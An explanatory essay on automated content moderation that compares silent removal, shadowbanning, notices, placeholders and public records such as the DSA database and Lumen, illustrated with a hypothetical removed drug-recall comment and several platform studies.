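# Notices, placeholders and audit trails for content that automated systems remove or alter

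## What a removal or an edit can leave behind

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts, comments, images and accounts that break the law or a service's own rules. On large platforms, software does much of this work. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires platforms to give users a reason when they restrict something a user posted, and to file a copy of that reason, without personal data, in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion of these filings from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software made 43% of those decisions with no person involved.

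A bad decision can be corrected only if someone notices it, and the chance of that depends on what the software leaves behind. When it removes, hides or rewrites a comment, it may leave nothing, or it may leave a line of grey text in the comment's place, a message to the commenter, or an entry in a publicly searchable log.

Suppose a medicines regulator recalls one batch of a blood-pressure tablet because of contamination. That evening, in an accurate comment under a video about the drug, a woman reports the recall, gives the batch number, and advises anyone who has a box from that batch to return it to a pharmacy. The platform bans medical misinformation, and its classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) puts her comment in that category, so the comment disappears.

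The case is invented but plausible. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* covers comments as well as videos, and bans material that contradicts health authorities on the treatment of specific conditions. YouTube warns in the policy that its rules may lag behind new guidance, and a recall is new guidance. The day before the recall, the official position was that the tablets were fine, so a warning about them would have looked like the false scares the rule is meant to stop. The wording of a warning may also do little to help software tell whether it is true. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a false health headline and a near copy that two small word changes make accurate. Meta writes that people see the difference fairly easily but software struggles with it.

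### From a comment to an action

A classifier first learns from cases that people have already judged, then scores each new comment. YouTube, for example, uses data from its earlier human reviews. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which a language model does the classifying. The developers combine an instruction, the written policy, the content and account details such as the biography and follower count into one prompt. They then use the model's output to estimate the probability that the content breaks the policy. Suppose the recall comment scores 0.97.

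The developers also need to set a cut-off, using examples whose right answers they know. They have to balance precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rule, against the share of all rule-breaking items that the software catches. At a cut-off of 0.95 the software removes the recall comment, while at 0.98 it leaves that comment up along with more comments that are actually false.

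The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions as an open data stream, which Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues used to audit the network in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). For images, Bluesky buys scores from a commercial classifier and uses published rules to turn them into labels. For example, a score of 0.96 or more for self-harm triggers the self-harm label. These rules come from code dated April 2024, and Bluesky may have changed them since. The researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them. In 1,000 random posts they found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6. Twenty-seven posts are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but a separate check also found 36 harmful image posts that Bluesky had missed. Of these, 22 had scored fairly close to a cut-off without reaching it.

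Doubtful cases may go to a person instead. YouTube writes that its systems act alone only when their confidence is high, and that in most cases they pass the content to a trained reviewer. Bluesky seems to divide the work similarly, since its label for pornography typically arrives within seconds of the post, while its label for rudeness took a median of 8.4 days. Software is taking on more of the work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a plan to move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new models consistently beat the company's existing systems in tests. People would still make the hardest decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

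Meta groups its own measures as "remove, reduce and inform", but internet services have used a wider range. The legal scholar Eric Goldman collected dozens of these measures in *Content Moderation Remedies*. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, 36 of them, including editing the content, stop short of removal.

Finally, the platform may tell someone. YouTube promises an email that explains the decision and the rule behind it. TikTok has told California that it notifies people when it removes their content, gives the reason and lets them appeal. But a platform can score content, decide and act without telling anybody, so it sends a notice only where a law or company policy calls for one and engineers have built the system to send it.

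### Who is in a position to notice

The recall comment's author knows what she wrote and can point to the regulator's announcement. She is best placed to show that the platform was wrong, if she finds out about the removal. People reading the comments under the video lose the warning, and some of them have the recalled product at home. They can hardly complain about a comment they never saw.

Auditors are outsiders, such as regulators, researchers and bodies that settle disputes, who check how a platform behaves. They may be the only ones who look at thousands of decisions together and could discover, for example, that the classifier removed every comment about the recall that week. They also have some success with single cases. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen Facebook and Instagram posts about breast cancer that Meta had removed as nudity. After its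 Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, raised the cases, Meta decided that all fifteen removals were errors.

### The traces, from least to most legible

A platform can remove a comment silently, leaving no placeholder in the thread and sending the author no message. Hiding a user on a YouTube channel has a similar effect. Other viewers stop seeing that person's comments, and the hidden user is not notified, according to PPC Land's *YouTube blocks live chat users for up to 24 hours*. Even a reader who knows that a comment existed cannot tell what happened to it. YouTube's *View, organize, or delete comments* lists three possible explanations for a missing comment: its writer deleted it, the channel owner deleted it, or it broke a policy.

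Auditors who study many posts can also struggle to tell why one disappeared. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) tracked Facebook posts from around the time of the US Capitol riot, but the data showed only that some had vanished. Facebook might have removed them, the page owner might have deleted them, or somebody might have changed a privacy setting. The researchers last saw 185 posts that owners had taken down voluntarily after a mean of 7.3 days, compared with 2.7 days for all vanished posts. This suggested that Facebook was behind most of the disappearances, but it could not establish the cause in any individual case.

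Reduced visibility leaves the comment up and shows it to fewer people. In *Learn about comments that aren't showing or have been removed*, YouTube explains that its "Top comments" view may leave out comments that it detects as potentially inappropriate, and advises commenters to look under "Newest first". Our author could find her comment that way and conclude that others see it too, while most readers never leave the default view. When the platform does not tell the author, people call this a shadowban, a word that also covers hiding a user's posts from everyone else. Auditors can measure reach, but Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, point out that view counts reflect both the platform's ranking and the audience's behaviour, and that only someone with the platform's internal logs could separate the two.

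A placeholder, or tombstone, marks the place where content used to be. The Santa Clara Principles, recommendations to platforms by civil-society groups, ask for "a notice posted at the original location" of removed content where appropriate. With a placeholder under the video, readers would know that a comment had been there, but not that it concerned their tablets.

With a notice, the platform privately tells the author that it acted. A removal explanation adds the rule or the reason. Under the Santa Clara Principles, a notice should include enough of the content to identify it, the specific clause it broke, how the platform detected it, whether a state actor was involved, and how to appeal. After Instagram's automated systems took down a permitted post about breast cancer symptoms, the Oversight Board told the company to inform users when automation had moderated their content.

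A removal notice that gives a reason can still leave the author stuck. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, posted a TikTok video with advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated systems flagged it, and the removal message cited the rule on violent and criminal behaviour. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how Full Fact appealed, lost, and could not find out whether a person had ever watched the video. TikTok restored the video and admitted a moderation error after Full Fact published its complaint. An author without a similar public platform might have got no further than the rejected appeal.

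People with no connection to a case can consult a public record of it. The EU's database holds one entry per decision, and platforms also publish periodic totals, as *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) sets out. An auditor who searched the database might find the date and ground for removing the recall comment, but not the comment itself, because the database leaves out moderated content. The DSA gives researchers a separate route to platform data, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that it has not proved reliable. Bluesky's stream is more useful because each label includes the address of the post. Singh and colleagues used those addresses to read 10.7 million of the posts that Bluesky labelled in 2025, out of 15.7 million labels on posts.

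An accurate record may still describe a mistake. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes a record's fidelity, meaning whether it accurately describes what happened and why, from whether the decision was right. In the recall case, an entry reading "removed by automated means as medical misinformation" would be faithful, but a reader would have to compare the comment with the regulator's announcement to see the error.

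| What the platform leaves | What the author sees | What readers see | What auditors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No message; perhaps a missing comment | An ordinary thread | A disappearance, if they kept an earlier copy |
| Reduced visibility | Her comment, with few replies | An ordinary thread, unless they re-sort it | Lower reach without a clear cause |
| Placeholder | A gap, if she goes back | A gap | Gaps to count, without the text |
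| Notice | The fact of the removal | Nothing | Nothing, unless she shares it |
| Explanation | The rule as well | Nothing | Nothing, unless she shares it |
| Public record | An entry, if she can find hers | An entry, if they search | Every filed decision; in the EU, without the text |

The rows run from less detail to more, but the more detailed options don't necessarily reach more people. A full explanation in the author's inbox doesn't help the reader with the contaminated tablets, who would get more from a one-line placeholder. Platforms can combine these options.

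### Why an edit is harder to catch

The discussion so far covers comments that are missing or hard to find, but software can also change a comment. In *Online Moderation*, Reagle summarises a taxonomy by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann that lists deletion and editing as separate techniques, either of which can be automatic or manual, open or secret.

Instead of removing the recall comment, the platform could run it through a language model that softens risky health claims. The comment under the woman's name might then read, "Some people have concerns about this medicine. Ask your pharmacist if you have questions." The new version leaves out the batch number and any mention of the regulator. Readers would take it for her own words, since nothing suggests that anything is missing. She would learn of the change only if she reread her comment. An auditor who collected the thread the next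 day would need the original to see anything wrong with it.

A removal leaves a gap that readers can find if they look, whereas an edit fills the gap with other text. This advantage of removal is easy to exaggerate, because nobody may notice a gap in a thread of four thousand comments. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a survey of internet censorship, similarly finds that outright removal is easy to notice, but subtler controls, such as silently altered search rankings and AI models whose answers follow a government's interests, are hard to detect. A vague answer from an AI assistant about the tablets is even harder to catch, because the person asking has no earlier version to compare it with.

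### How much must be visible, and to whom?

Somebody has to see enough to detect errors and abuse, but showing everything to everyone causes problems. A placeholder that quoted the removed text would publish it again. A notice prompts a spammer to open a new account, and Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023) say in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* that platforms shadowban because of this kind of evasion. The Santa Clara Principles accept exceptions to notice for spam, phishing and malware, as long as the platform's rules spell them out. But secrecy can hinder outside review. The Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court in the EU, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases platforms cannot or will not hand over the content it needs for an independent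 review.

Detecting abuse also requires different evidence from detecting an error. To find the mistake in the recall case, a person needs the comment, the rule and the regulator's announcement. Suppose instead that a friend of the tablet's manufacturer worked at the platform and lowered the cut-off for comments that name the drug. The comment, the rule, the score and any notice to the author would be the same as before. The change to the cut-off would be the only sign of abuse, and nobody outside the company could see it unless the platform kept a record of who changed its settings and when.

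## Silent removal and shadowbanning

An author who gets no message has to judge from replies and view counts whether a platform has hidden her work, and how well that works depends on how the platform hid it. The word "shadowban" dates from 2001, when it meant that an online forum showed a person's posts only to that person. Risius and Blasiak (2024), in *Shadowbanning*, trace its wider fame to 2018, when US conservatives accused Twitter of leaving prominent Republicans out of its search suggestions. Because the word now covers milder measures too, platforms' denials are hard to interpret. In 2018 Twitter denied shadowbanning, which it defined as secretly making a person's content undiscoverable to everyone else. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning*, points out that this denial left open whether Twitter ranked posts lower without notice.

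### Four ways to hide a post

Risius and Blasiak distinguish four forms of shadowbanning. The harshest is the ghost ban, the original form used on forums. When software assembles a page of comments, it can leave out the hidden ones for every viewer except their author. The woman who warned about the recalled tablets would see her comment in its usual place, with no replies.

In a search ban, a platform removes a post or an account from its search index, the stored list used to find which posts contain which words. Anyone who has the address can still open the post, but nobody will find it by searching. The Blog of the APA's *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025) describes a variant in which a post carries a hashtag but doesn't appear when other users look up that hashtag. Google does something similar to whole websites. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search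 and Shadow Banning* (2026), it has delisted or downranked sites that infringe copyright since at least 2012.

A search-suggestion ban is milder. The platform stops suggesting the account as someone types, but people can still find it by searching for the full name. The Republicans complained about this kind of ban.

Downtiering leaves a post in the feed or search results but makes people less likely to come across it. A feed typically scores each candidate post, based largely on how likely the viewer is to engage with it, and shows the highest scores first. Leerssen proposes defining demotion as an adjustment the platform makes to that score afterwards. If the recall comment scored 0.60 and the platform multiplied this by 0.1, it would drop to 0.06 and rank below hundreds of others. Twitter has also moved replies to the bottom of the page, behind a prompt to show more. In *Do Not Recommend*,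 Gillespie (2022) calls such measures "reduction" and notes that the industry has no settled term for them.

A dull post with a score of 0.06 has suffered no penalty, but from outside it looks the same as a demoted one.

### How users try to find out

In a 2022 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit, Gabriel Nicholas presented survey results showing that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had hidden or demoted their content without telling them. Ibrahim and Girmay report that the most common sign was a drop in engagement, which 44% of these people mentioned, and that 42% had checked from a second account. Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter* puts the number who believed this at 274 of 1,205 respondents. That is well above one in ten, so CDT probably recruited some of these people specially.

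Checking from a second account works fairly well for the three harsher forms, because the post, search result or suggestion either appears or doesn't. According to Risius and Blasiak, studies that ran such tests on between 41,000 and more than 2.5 million Twitter accounts found that Twitter had shadowbanned 3% to 6.2% of them at least once. Accounts that were less than two weeks old, had under 200 followers or behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned. Several public tools once let anyone run a similar check, but many have stopped working.

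Authors can't reliably detect downtiering by checking from a second account. Platforms personalise feeds, so a post's absence from another account's feed proves little. A fall in views can also have other causes, such as followers losing interest, rivals posting something better, or the platform changing its ranking for everybody. Most platforms show authors little more than total views and reactions, which aren't enough to distinguish these causes. Leerssen adds that a platform could reduce a post's visibility gradually, so that the author never sees a sudden drop.

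### An audit of TikTok

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Ibrahim and Girmay found in July 2026. They wanted to know whether TikTok was suppressing one side of a political argument. Before collecting data, they chose 67 public accounts and sorted them into opposing sides on three subjects: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, their software recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves of 2,753 videos every hour, producing 556,946 readings. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

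They first pooled all the hourly readings from each side, much as some published comparisons pool posts. The gap in reach looked overwhelming both on Trump and on Israel and Palestine. If the sides had equal reach, the test put the probability of so large a gap below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. They then reduced each account to the reach of its median video and compared accounts, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The probabilities were 0.71 on Trump (17 accounts against 14) and 0.81 on Israel and Palestine (13 against 12), so differences at least this large would turn up by chance most of the time. Immigration had too few accounts to support a conclusion.

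Pooling went wrong because successive readings of one video are nearly identical. The median video had 99 readings, which pooling treated as 99 independent observations. The researchers estimated that their 173,050 readings on the three subjects carried about as much information as 960 separate videos. They also shuffled the accounts between sides at random 3,000 times, which removed any real difference. The pooled test still found a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the account-level test.

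The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to how TikTok treated them. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Israeli videos were typically 128 hours old when the software first recorded them, while pro-Palestinian ones were less than an hour old. Most of the pro-Palestinian posts were in Arabic. The same differences affect a creator who compares her views with a rival's, and she usually can't measure them.

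These results don't show that TikTok suppressed nothing. With so few accounts, the test could rule out only large gaps in reach, roughly those in which an account from one side outperforms an account from the other in three out of four pairings. It also compared whole sides, so it could not show whether TikTok had demoted a particular video or creator. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more reactions per view, and the researchers think a keener audience explains this better than suppression does. I put less weight on that finding than on the lack of a detected gap in reach, because demotion could also produce it. If TikTok stopped showing a video to strangers, most of the remaining viewers would be fans, who like and share more.

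### What hiding does to behaviour

Platforms hope that hiding offensive posts will also improve the conversation. Nextdoor, a network that neighbours join with their real names and home addresses, tested this in two randomised trials. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) analysed 100,000 members in each trial, half with a filter and half who saw everything.

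The 2022 trial covered comments, and the filter hid one only after a member had reported it and a model had judged that moderators would probably remove it. By then many people had usually read it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, software scored each new post and comment for toxicity almost immediately, and the filter hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

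In the 2022 trial, the researchers found no significant effect on eleven other measures, which covered visits, reading, posting and the writing of offensive comments. In the later trial, they found one small effect among thirteen other measures. The average toxicity of the comments that members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it. Both trials were large enough to detect very small effects. But offensive posts were already rare, making up roughly one in 1,700 of the posts that unfiltered members viewed in the later trial. Removing 95% of them left people with nearly the same feed, so it is not surprising that they visited as often as before.

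The trials can't show what secret demotion does to an author, because the researchers randomised viewers. A rude comment was hidden from members with the filter and visible to those without it, whichever group its author was in. Comparing the groups therefore shows what happens to people who see offensive content less often, but little about what happens to people whose own comments lose their audience. The comment filter was also not secret, because threads had a switch that showed all comments, though members used it in under 1% of the cases where it appeared. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while the researchers kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish.

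*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analyses 412 million public Facebook comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Above one cut-off, it hid the comment from readers unless they changed their settings to show all comments. Above a higher cut-off, it deleted the comment and sent the author a warning. Other readers saw no sign that a comment was missing.

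The researchers used the cut-offs as a substitute for an experiment. A comment that scores just above the line is almost the same as one that scores just below it, so if the two authors behave differently afterwards, the likely cause is what Facebook did at the line. This method is called regression discontinuity. The line was not perfectly sharp, because user reports could bring down a comment below it and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

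effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the line) ÷ (jump in the probability of deletion at the line)

If the chance of deletion rises by 40 percentage points at the threshold, and authors just above it commit 0.05 fewer later violations on average than those just below it, then each deletion accounts for an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125 fewer violations.

Deletion reduced both violations and posting among commenters who had not recently broken the rules. Over the next seven days, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments per person, a large drop compared with the average of 0.23 for people just below the deletion threshold. They also posted about 4.6 fewer comments. After four weeks, their posting had largely recovered, but violations remained lower. Hiding comments had no significant effect on commenters or threads, although the samples were several times larger.

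Grüning and Katsaros think the warning is the most straightforward explanation, since deletion came with one and hiding did not. That is plausible, but the Facebook data can't confirm it. At the higher cut-off, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author, and it also blocked repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours. Hiding began at a lower score, where the comments were presumably milder. To separate the effect of the warning from that of deletion, Facebook would have had to delete some comments without a warning or hide some with one.

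The results for threads don't settle it either. In threads of 20 or fewer comments, Facebook also took action against fewer comments by other participants after it deleted a comment, though it had not warned those people. Perhaps deleting a threat led to fewer angry replies, or perhaps the warned author calmed down and gave the others less to react to.

The outcome measure also has a problem, because the researchers counted a violation when Facebook's systems hid or deleted a comment. It would record an improvement if a commenter learned from the warning to be civil, but also if the commenter learned to disguise threats from the software, which is what defenders of silent removal worry about.

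### The argument for silence

The best case for silent removal comes from security engineers. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook fought phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over their passwords. Facebook detects the attackers' messages and responds, and the response works until the attackers notice it and change their method. Facebook gains from every hour they spend sending messages nobody receives, so it let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. Notifying the account would have ended that advantage immediately.

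Spammers and phishers do adapt to filters. Phishers had already beaten an earlier text filter by inserting punctuation, formatting code and images into their messages. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on email, describes the same tricks and predicts that spammers will eventually find a way around any new filter.

But Stein and colleagues did not apply this reasoning to everyone who caused trouble. Facebook deleted fake accounts and returned hijacked ones to their owners. For ordinary users who annoyed others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers, the engineers recommended education. Someone who loses her temper in one argument surely belongs in this last group. A determined harasser is a harder case, because he may open a new account after a notice, whereas under a ghost ban he may keep writing posts that nobody sees, at least until the lack of any reaction makes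 him suspicious. The evidence from phishing doesn't show how long that takes.

Silent moderation also works poorly against professional spammers, who can routinely check from a second account whether their posts are visible. Stein and colleagues mention having to subvert attackers' "canaries", the test messages or accounts that reveal whether an attack is still getting through. Ordinary users don't run such checks, but Leerssen argues that all but the least popular authors soon notice a removal or a ghost ban, because every reaction stops. Demotion stays secret much longer, and platforms use it heavily on borderline posts, which come close to breaking a rule without doing so, so the people with the weakest case against them are the least likely to find out.

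Platforms have other reasons to prefer silence. In *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, Hojati and Nault list fewer appeals, less backlash and protection of detection systems from reverse engineering among the benefits. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that shadowbanning carries less risk for a platform because it is hard to confirm. Leerssen gives the example of YouTube, which used to not tell creators which of their videos had lost advertising income. In 2018 it began to show this for each video. Creators protested that the decisions were inconsistent and discriminatory, and some switched to other platforms or to direct donations. Most of this reaction was criticism, and avoiding criticism is a poor reason for secrecy.

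### What it costs people hidden by mistake

If a platform ghost-banned the recall comment, the commenter would have no reason to appeal, so the platform would not learn of the error and the classifier would keep making it. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) similarly complained that users may not even realise that moderation has happened, and so can't give the platform useful feedback.

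Newcomers are especially exposed to shadowbans. On Twitter, new accounts and accounts with few followers were more likely to be shadowbanned. Many spam accounts fit that description, but so does a person who joined last week, and that person has too little engagement to notice a drop. Stein and colleagues accepted that fast filters catch innocent people. They preferred a 2% false alarm rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. This seems sensible if innocent users can get their accounts or posts back quickly, but they can't ask for that if they don't know a filter caught them.

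Secrecy also affects users whose posts were never hidden, because once they know that platforms quietly demote posts, any drop in engagement may look like a punishment. CDT's respondents most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%). In the two dozen interviews Nicholas recounts in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, people repeatedly described feeling targeted for breaking a rule they had not known about. Some of them may have been wrong about the cause, as the TikTok audit suggests, but the platforms gave them no way to find out.

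Risius and Blasiak cite another survey, which deliberately included many people from racial, ethnic and sexual minorities. Almost 22% of its respondents reported a shadowban. People described harms including frustration, self-censorship and lost income. These are self-reports, so they reflect suspected as well as actual shadowbans. One of the researchers, Samuel Mayworm, urged platforms to explain why they suppress certain categories of content instead of denying that they do, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning some marginalized social media users believe their content is suppressed* (2024).

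### Would a late or partial notice do?

A platform could hide a post at once and tell its author later. In one phishing attack that Stein and colleagues charted, Facebook detected the campaign in its eighth hour and began to reduce it. A notice a week later would have given the attackers little they could still use. For the recall comment, a week is far too long to help readers who take the tablets every day. But even a late notice would let the author appeal and the platform correct its classifier, which is better than never telling the author. The delay should probably depend on the rule, with days for suspected phishing and none for a health claim.

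A platform could also tell the author straight away that it has limited the post, and under which rule, without revealing which words, links or internet addresses led to the detection. Leerssen finds a precedent in an older EU law on platforms' business users, which lets platforms withhold information that would help someone manipulate search results. Partial notice keeps the detection method secret, but it still reveals that the account has stopped reaching anyone, which Facebook wanted to hide from phishers. It therefore suits an ordinary user whose post lost visibility, and does little against organised fraud.

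Another approach is to withhold notice only from certain users. Leerssen discusses exemptions for repeat offenders, new accounts, and violations of especially serious rules, such as those on child abuse material. An exemption for new accounts would cover those that spammers open after a ban, but it would also leave honest newcomers uninformed. It would also miss hijacked accounts, which Stein and colleagues explain are more valuable to attackers than fake ones because friends already trust them. The DSA, which requires notice for demotions as well as removals, has a narrower exemption for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume.

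None of these studies tested notice by itself, though a platform could do so fairly safely. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that randomised trials of moderation are awkward because harmful posts must stay up for the comparison group. A trial of notices avoids this problem because the platform would hide every post that breaks the rule and randomly vary whether the user is told immediately, a week later or not at all. Human reviewers would read the users' later posts to catch disguised threats, and the platform would count the new accounts each group opened.

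## Placeholders that tell readers something is gone

People reading the comments under the drug video learn that one was removed only if the platform leaves a mark in its place. These marks range from a three-digit code to a full page of explanation, and most omit something a reader would want to know.

### Web status codes

When a browser requests a page, the server's reply starts with a three-digit status code. The code 404, "Not Found", means that the server has nothing to show at that address, or that its operator doesn't want to reveal whether anything is there. The visitor may have mistyped the address, or someone may have deleted the page. The more specific code 410, "Gone", means that a page used to be there and is probably gone for good. Neither code includes a reason, but the operator can write one on the page sent with it.

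A third code, 451, means that content is unavailable because of a legal demand. The number is a reference to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about burning books. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) recommends that the accompanying page identify who made the demand, under which law, and which people and material it covers. It also recommends a machine-readable link, labelled "blocked-by", that identifies whoever is carrying out the block, not the authority that ordered it. This may be an internet provider rather than the website.

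An operator can comply with a legal demand but send a plain 404 instead of a 451. Some authorities may also forbid operators to disclose a demand, so Bray warns that software can't rely on the 451 code. Although a 451 indicates that content was blocked for legal reasons, a visitor who sees a 404 can't rule out a legal block.

### Threads, albums and search results

The web standards body W3C publishes ActivityStreams, a vocabulary that social networks such as Mastodon use to exchange posts. It includes an object called a Tombstone, which takes the place of deleted content. According to W3C, its `formerType` field holds the type of content deleted, such as an image, and its `deleted` field holds the date and time of deletion. redaktor's *Tombstone*, a page of software documentation, gives the example of an album of three holiday photos. After someone deletes the second photo, the album still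 has three entries, with a Tombstone in the middle. The object has no dedicated field for who deleted the photo or why. A developer could add this in a general text field, but otherwise readers can't tell whether the user or a moderator deleted it.

Reddit shows "[deleted]" in place of a comment that its author deleted and "[removed]" in place of one that moderators or their software took down. A comment with no replies usually disappears without either label. Reddit has also long kept showing authors their own removed comments unchanged, so other readers could see a removal that the author might not know about unless a moderator sent a message.

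When Google removes a search result after a legal complaint, it may add a line at the bottom of the results page that links to a copy of the complaint in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests. Wendy Seltzer founded Lumen in 2002 at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. By mid-2025 it held about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. For a copyright complaint, Google generally sends Lumen the names of the complainant and the rights holder, the reported addresses, the date, the country and the explanation given, according to its *About Lumen* page. For defamation, Google usually withholds the complainant's name.

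The link lets readers examine the complaint as well as see that something is missing, but they have to scroll to the bottom of the results to find it, as Search Engine Journal points out. Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen database enables Wall Street Journal investigation* (2020) describes how reporters used the archive to uncover fake removal requests sent to Google. The archive records requests rather than removals, and Lumen warns in *About Us* that a filed notice may be invalid and that the recipient may not have acted on it. The two can differ widely. Van der Sar reports in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that most of the addresses Google's biggest copyright complainant reported in November 2026 were not in Google's search index in the first place.

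Some placeholders appear only in one country. In January 2023 India's information ministry ordered Twitter, now X, to remove fifty tweets about a BBC documentary critical of the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Lumen, which received a copy of the order from Twitter, reports that Twitter withheld the tweets in India. A user there would see a notice that Twitter had withheld the tweet in response to a legal demand, while people elsewhere could still read it. Twitter also marked withheld tweets in the data it gave developers, so outsiders could count them. *Censorship, Self-censorship, and Anti-censorship on a Chinese Social Media* (2022) cites a study by Tanash and colleagues that found over a quarter of a million censored tweets among 20 million from Turkey in late 2014 and early 2015, more than Twitter had reported.

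### Wikipedia and academic journals

Wikipedia's volunteer administrators can remove content in three ways, each of which leaves a different amount of evidence. When they delete a whole article, a public log records the administrator's username, the time and the reason. Readers can no longer see the text, but other administrators can still read and restore it.

Wikipedia saves a new version of an article with every edit and lists all versions in a public history. Using revision deletion, an administrator can hide a single version's text, the editor's comment on it, or the editor's name. The entry stays in the history, greyed and struck through, and the log records the action.

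Suppression also hides material from administrators. On the English Wikipedia, only a few dozen specially appointed users can read it, and the log of their actions is private. They use suppression for material such as home addresses and potentially libellous claims. A struck-through entry usually remains in the article's history, so readers can tell that something is missing but can't look up who hid it or why.

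Academic journals leave the most detailed placeholders. When a journal retracts an article, the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, recommends a free public notice that states who is retracting it and why. The article normally stays online, marked as retracted, so that researchers who cited it can see what was wrong. If a publisher must take a work down, it is good practice to keep its digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference number, pointing to a tombstone page, so that old citations still lead to an explanation. The page gives the title, the authors and a note that the work is no longer available.

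### What to include

Designers of placeholders have to decide whether to show who acted, under which rule and when, and whether a copy survives.

| Placeholder | Who acted | Rule or reason | Date | Surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | No | No | No | Unknown |
| 410 | No | No | No | Unknown |
| 451, completed as Bray recommends | Whoever blocks the page, and whoever demanded it | The law | No | Sometimes available from another country |
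| ActivityStreams Tombstone | No | Only if someone adds text | Yes | Unknown |
| Reddit's "[removed]" | Moderators or software, not the author | No | No | The author may still see the text |
| Google's line with a Lumen link | Google, and often the complainant | The complaint | Date of the request | The page itself stays online |
| Withheld tweet | Twitter, after a legal demand | No specific law | No | Visible in other countries |
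| Wikipedia's deletion log | A named administrator | Yes | Yes | Administrators can read it |
| Wikipedia's suppression | No | No | Date of the edit only | A few dozen users can read it |
| Retraction notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually public |

For most readers, the most important of these is who acted. If the author of the recall comment deleted it herself, she may have found a mistake in the batch number, but if the platform removed it, she may still believe it is correct. A date also helps, because a reader who sees that the platform removed a health comment on the evening of a recall has some reason to check the news.

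Naming the broken rule in a placeholder is riskier because it publicly accuses the author. "Removed for harassment" under a person's name is a serious charge, and the software may have misread a joke. Platforms can reduce the harm by leaving the name off the placeholder, although replies may still address the author by name. Keeping a copy of the removed content lets platforms reverse mistakes, but the stored material may be private or illegal.

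Platforms remove far more than journals do, so nobody could write a page about each comment. But software that removes a comment already records which rule it applied and when, so it can fill in a standard sentence with those details. To avoid clutter, it could combine obvious spam into one line, such as "The platform removed 212 comments as spam."

Platforms also need to exempt phishing messages from placeholders, because an attacker who checks from a second account would find the tombstone.

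### What a placeholder can give away

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to drop certain results from searches for their name, for example because the information is out of date. This is often called the right to be forgotten. The pages stay online, and searches for other words can still find them.

If Google removed a newspaper report about a woman's fifteen-year-old bankruptcy at her request and wrote beneath the results, "We removed one article about this person's bankruptcy," the notice would reveal what she had asked Google to hide. Even "We removed one result for this name" could prompt an employer to try another search engine. On searches for most names, Google instead warns that some results may have been removed under European data protection law. It shows this warning whether or not it has removed anything, so readers can't tell whether the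 list is complete. European data protection authorities accepted such a warning only if users can't infer from it that a particular person made a request.

Notices to publishers can cause the same problem. In July 2014 Google told the BBC that it had delisted a blog post by the journalist Robert Peston about Stan O'Neal, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch. Google protected the person who asked for the removal by not naming them, but after Peston wrote an article about it, many people wrongly assumed that O'Neal had made the request. The request was actually about a reader's comment under the post.

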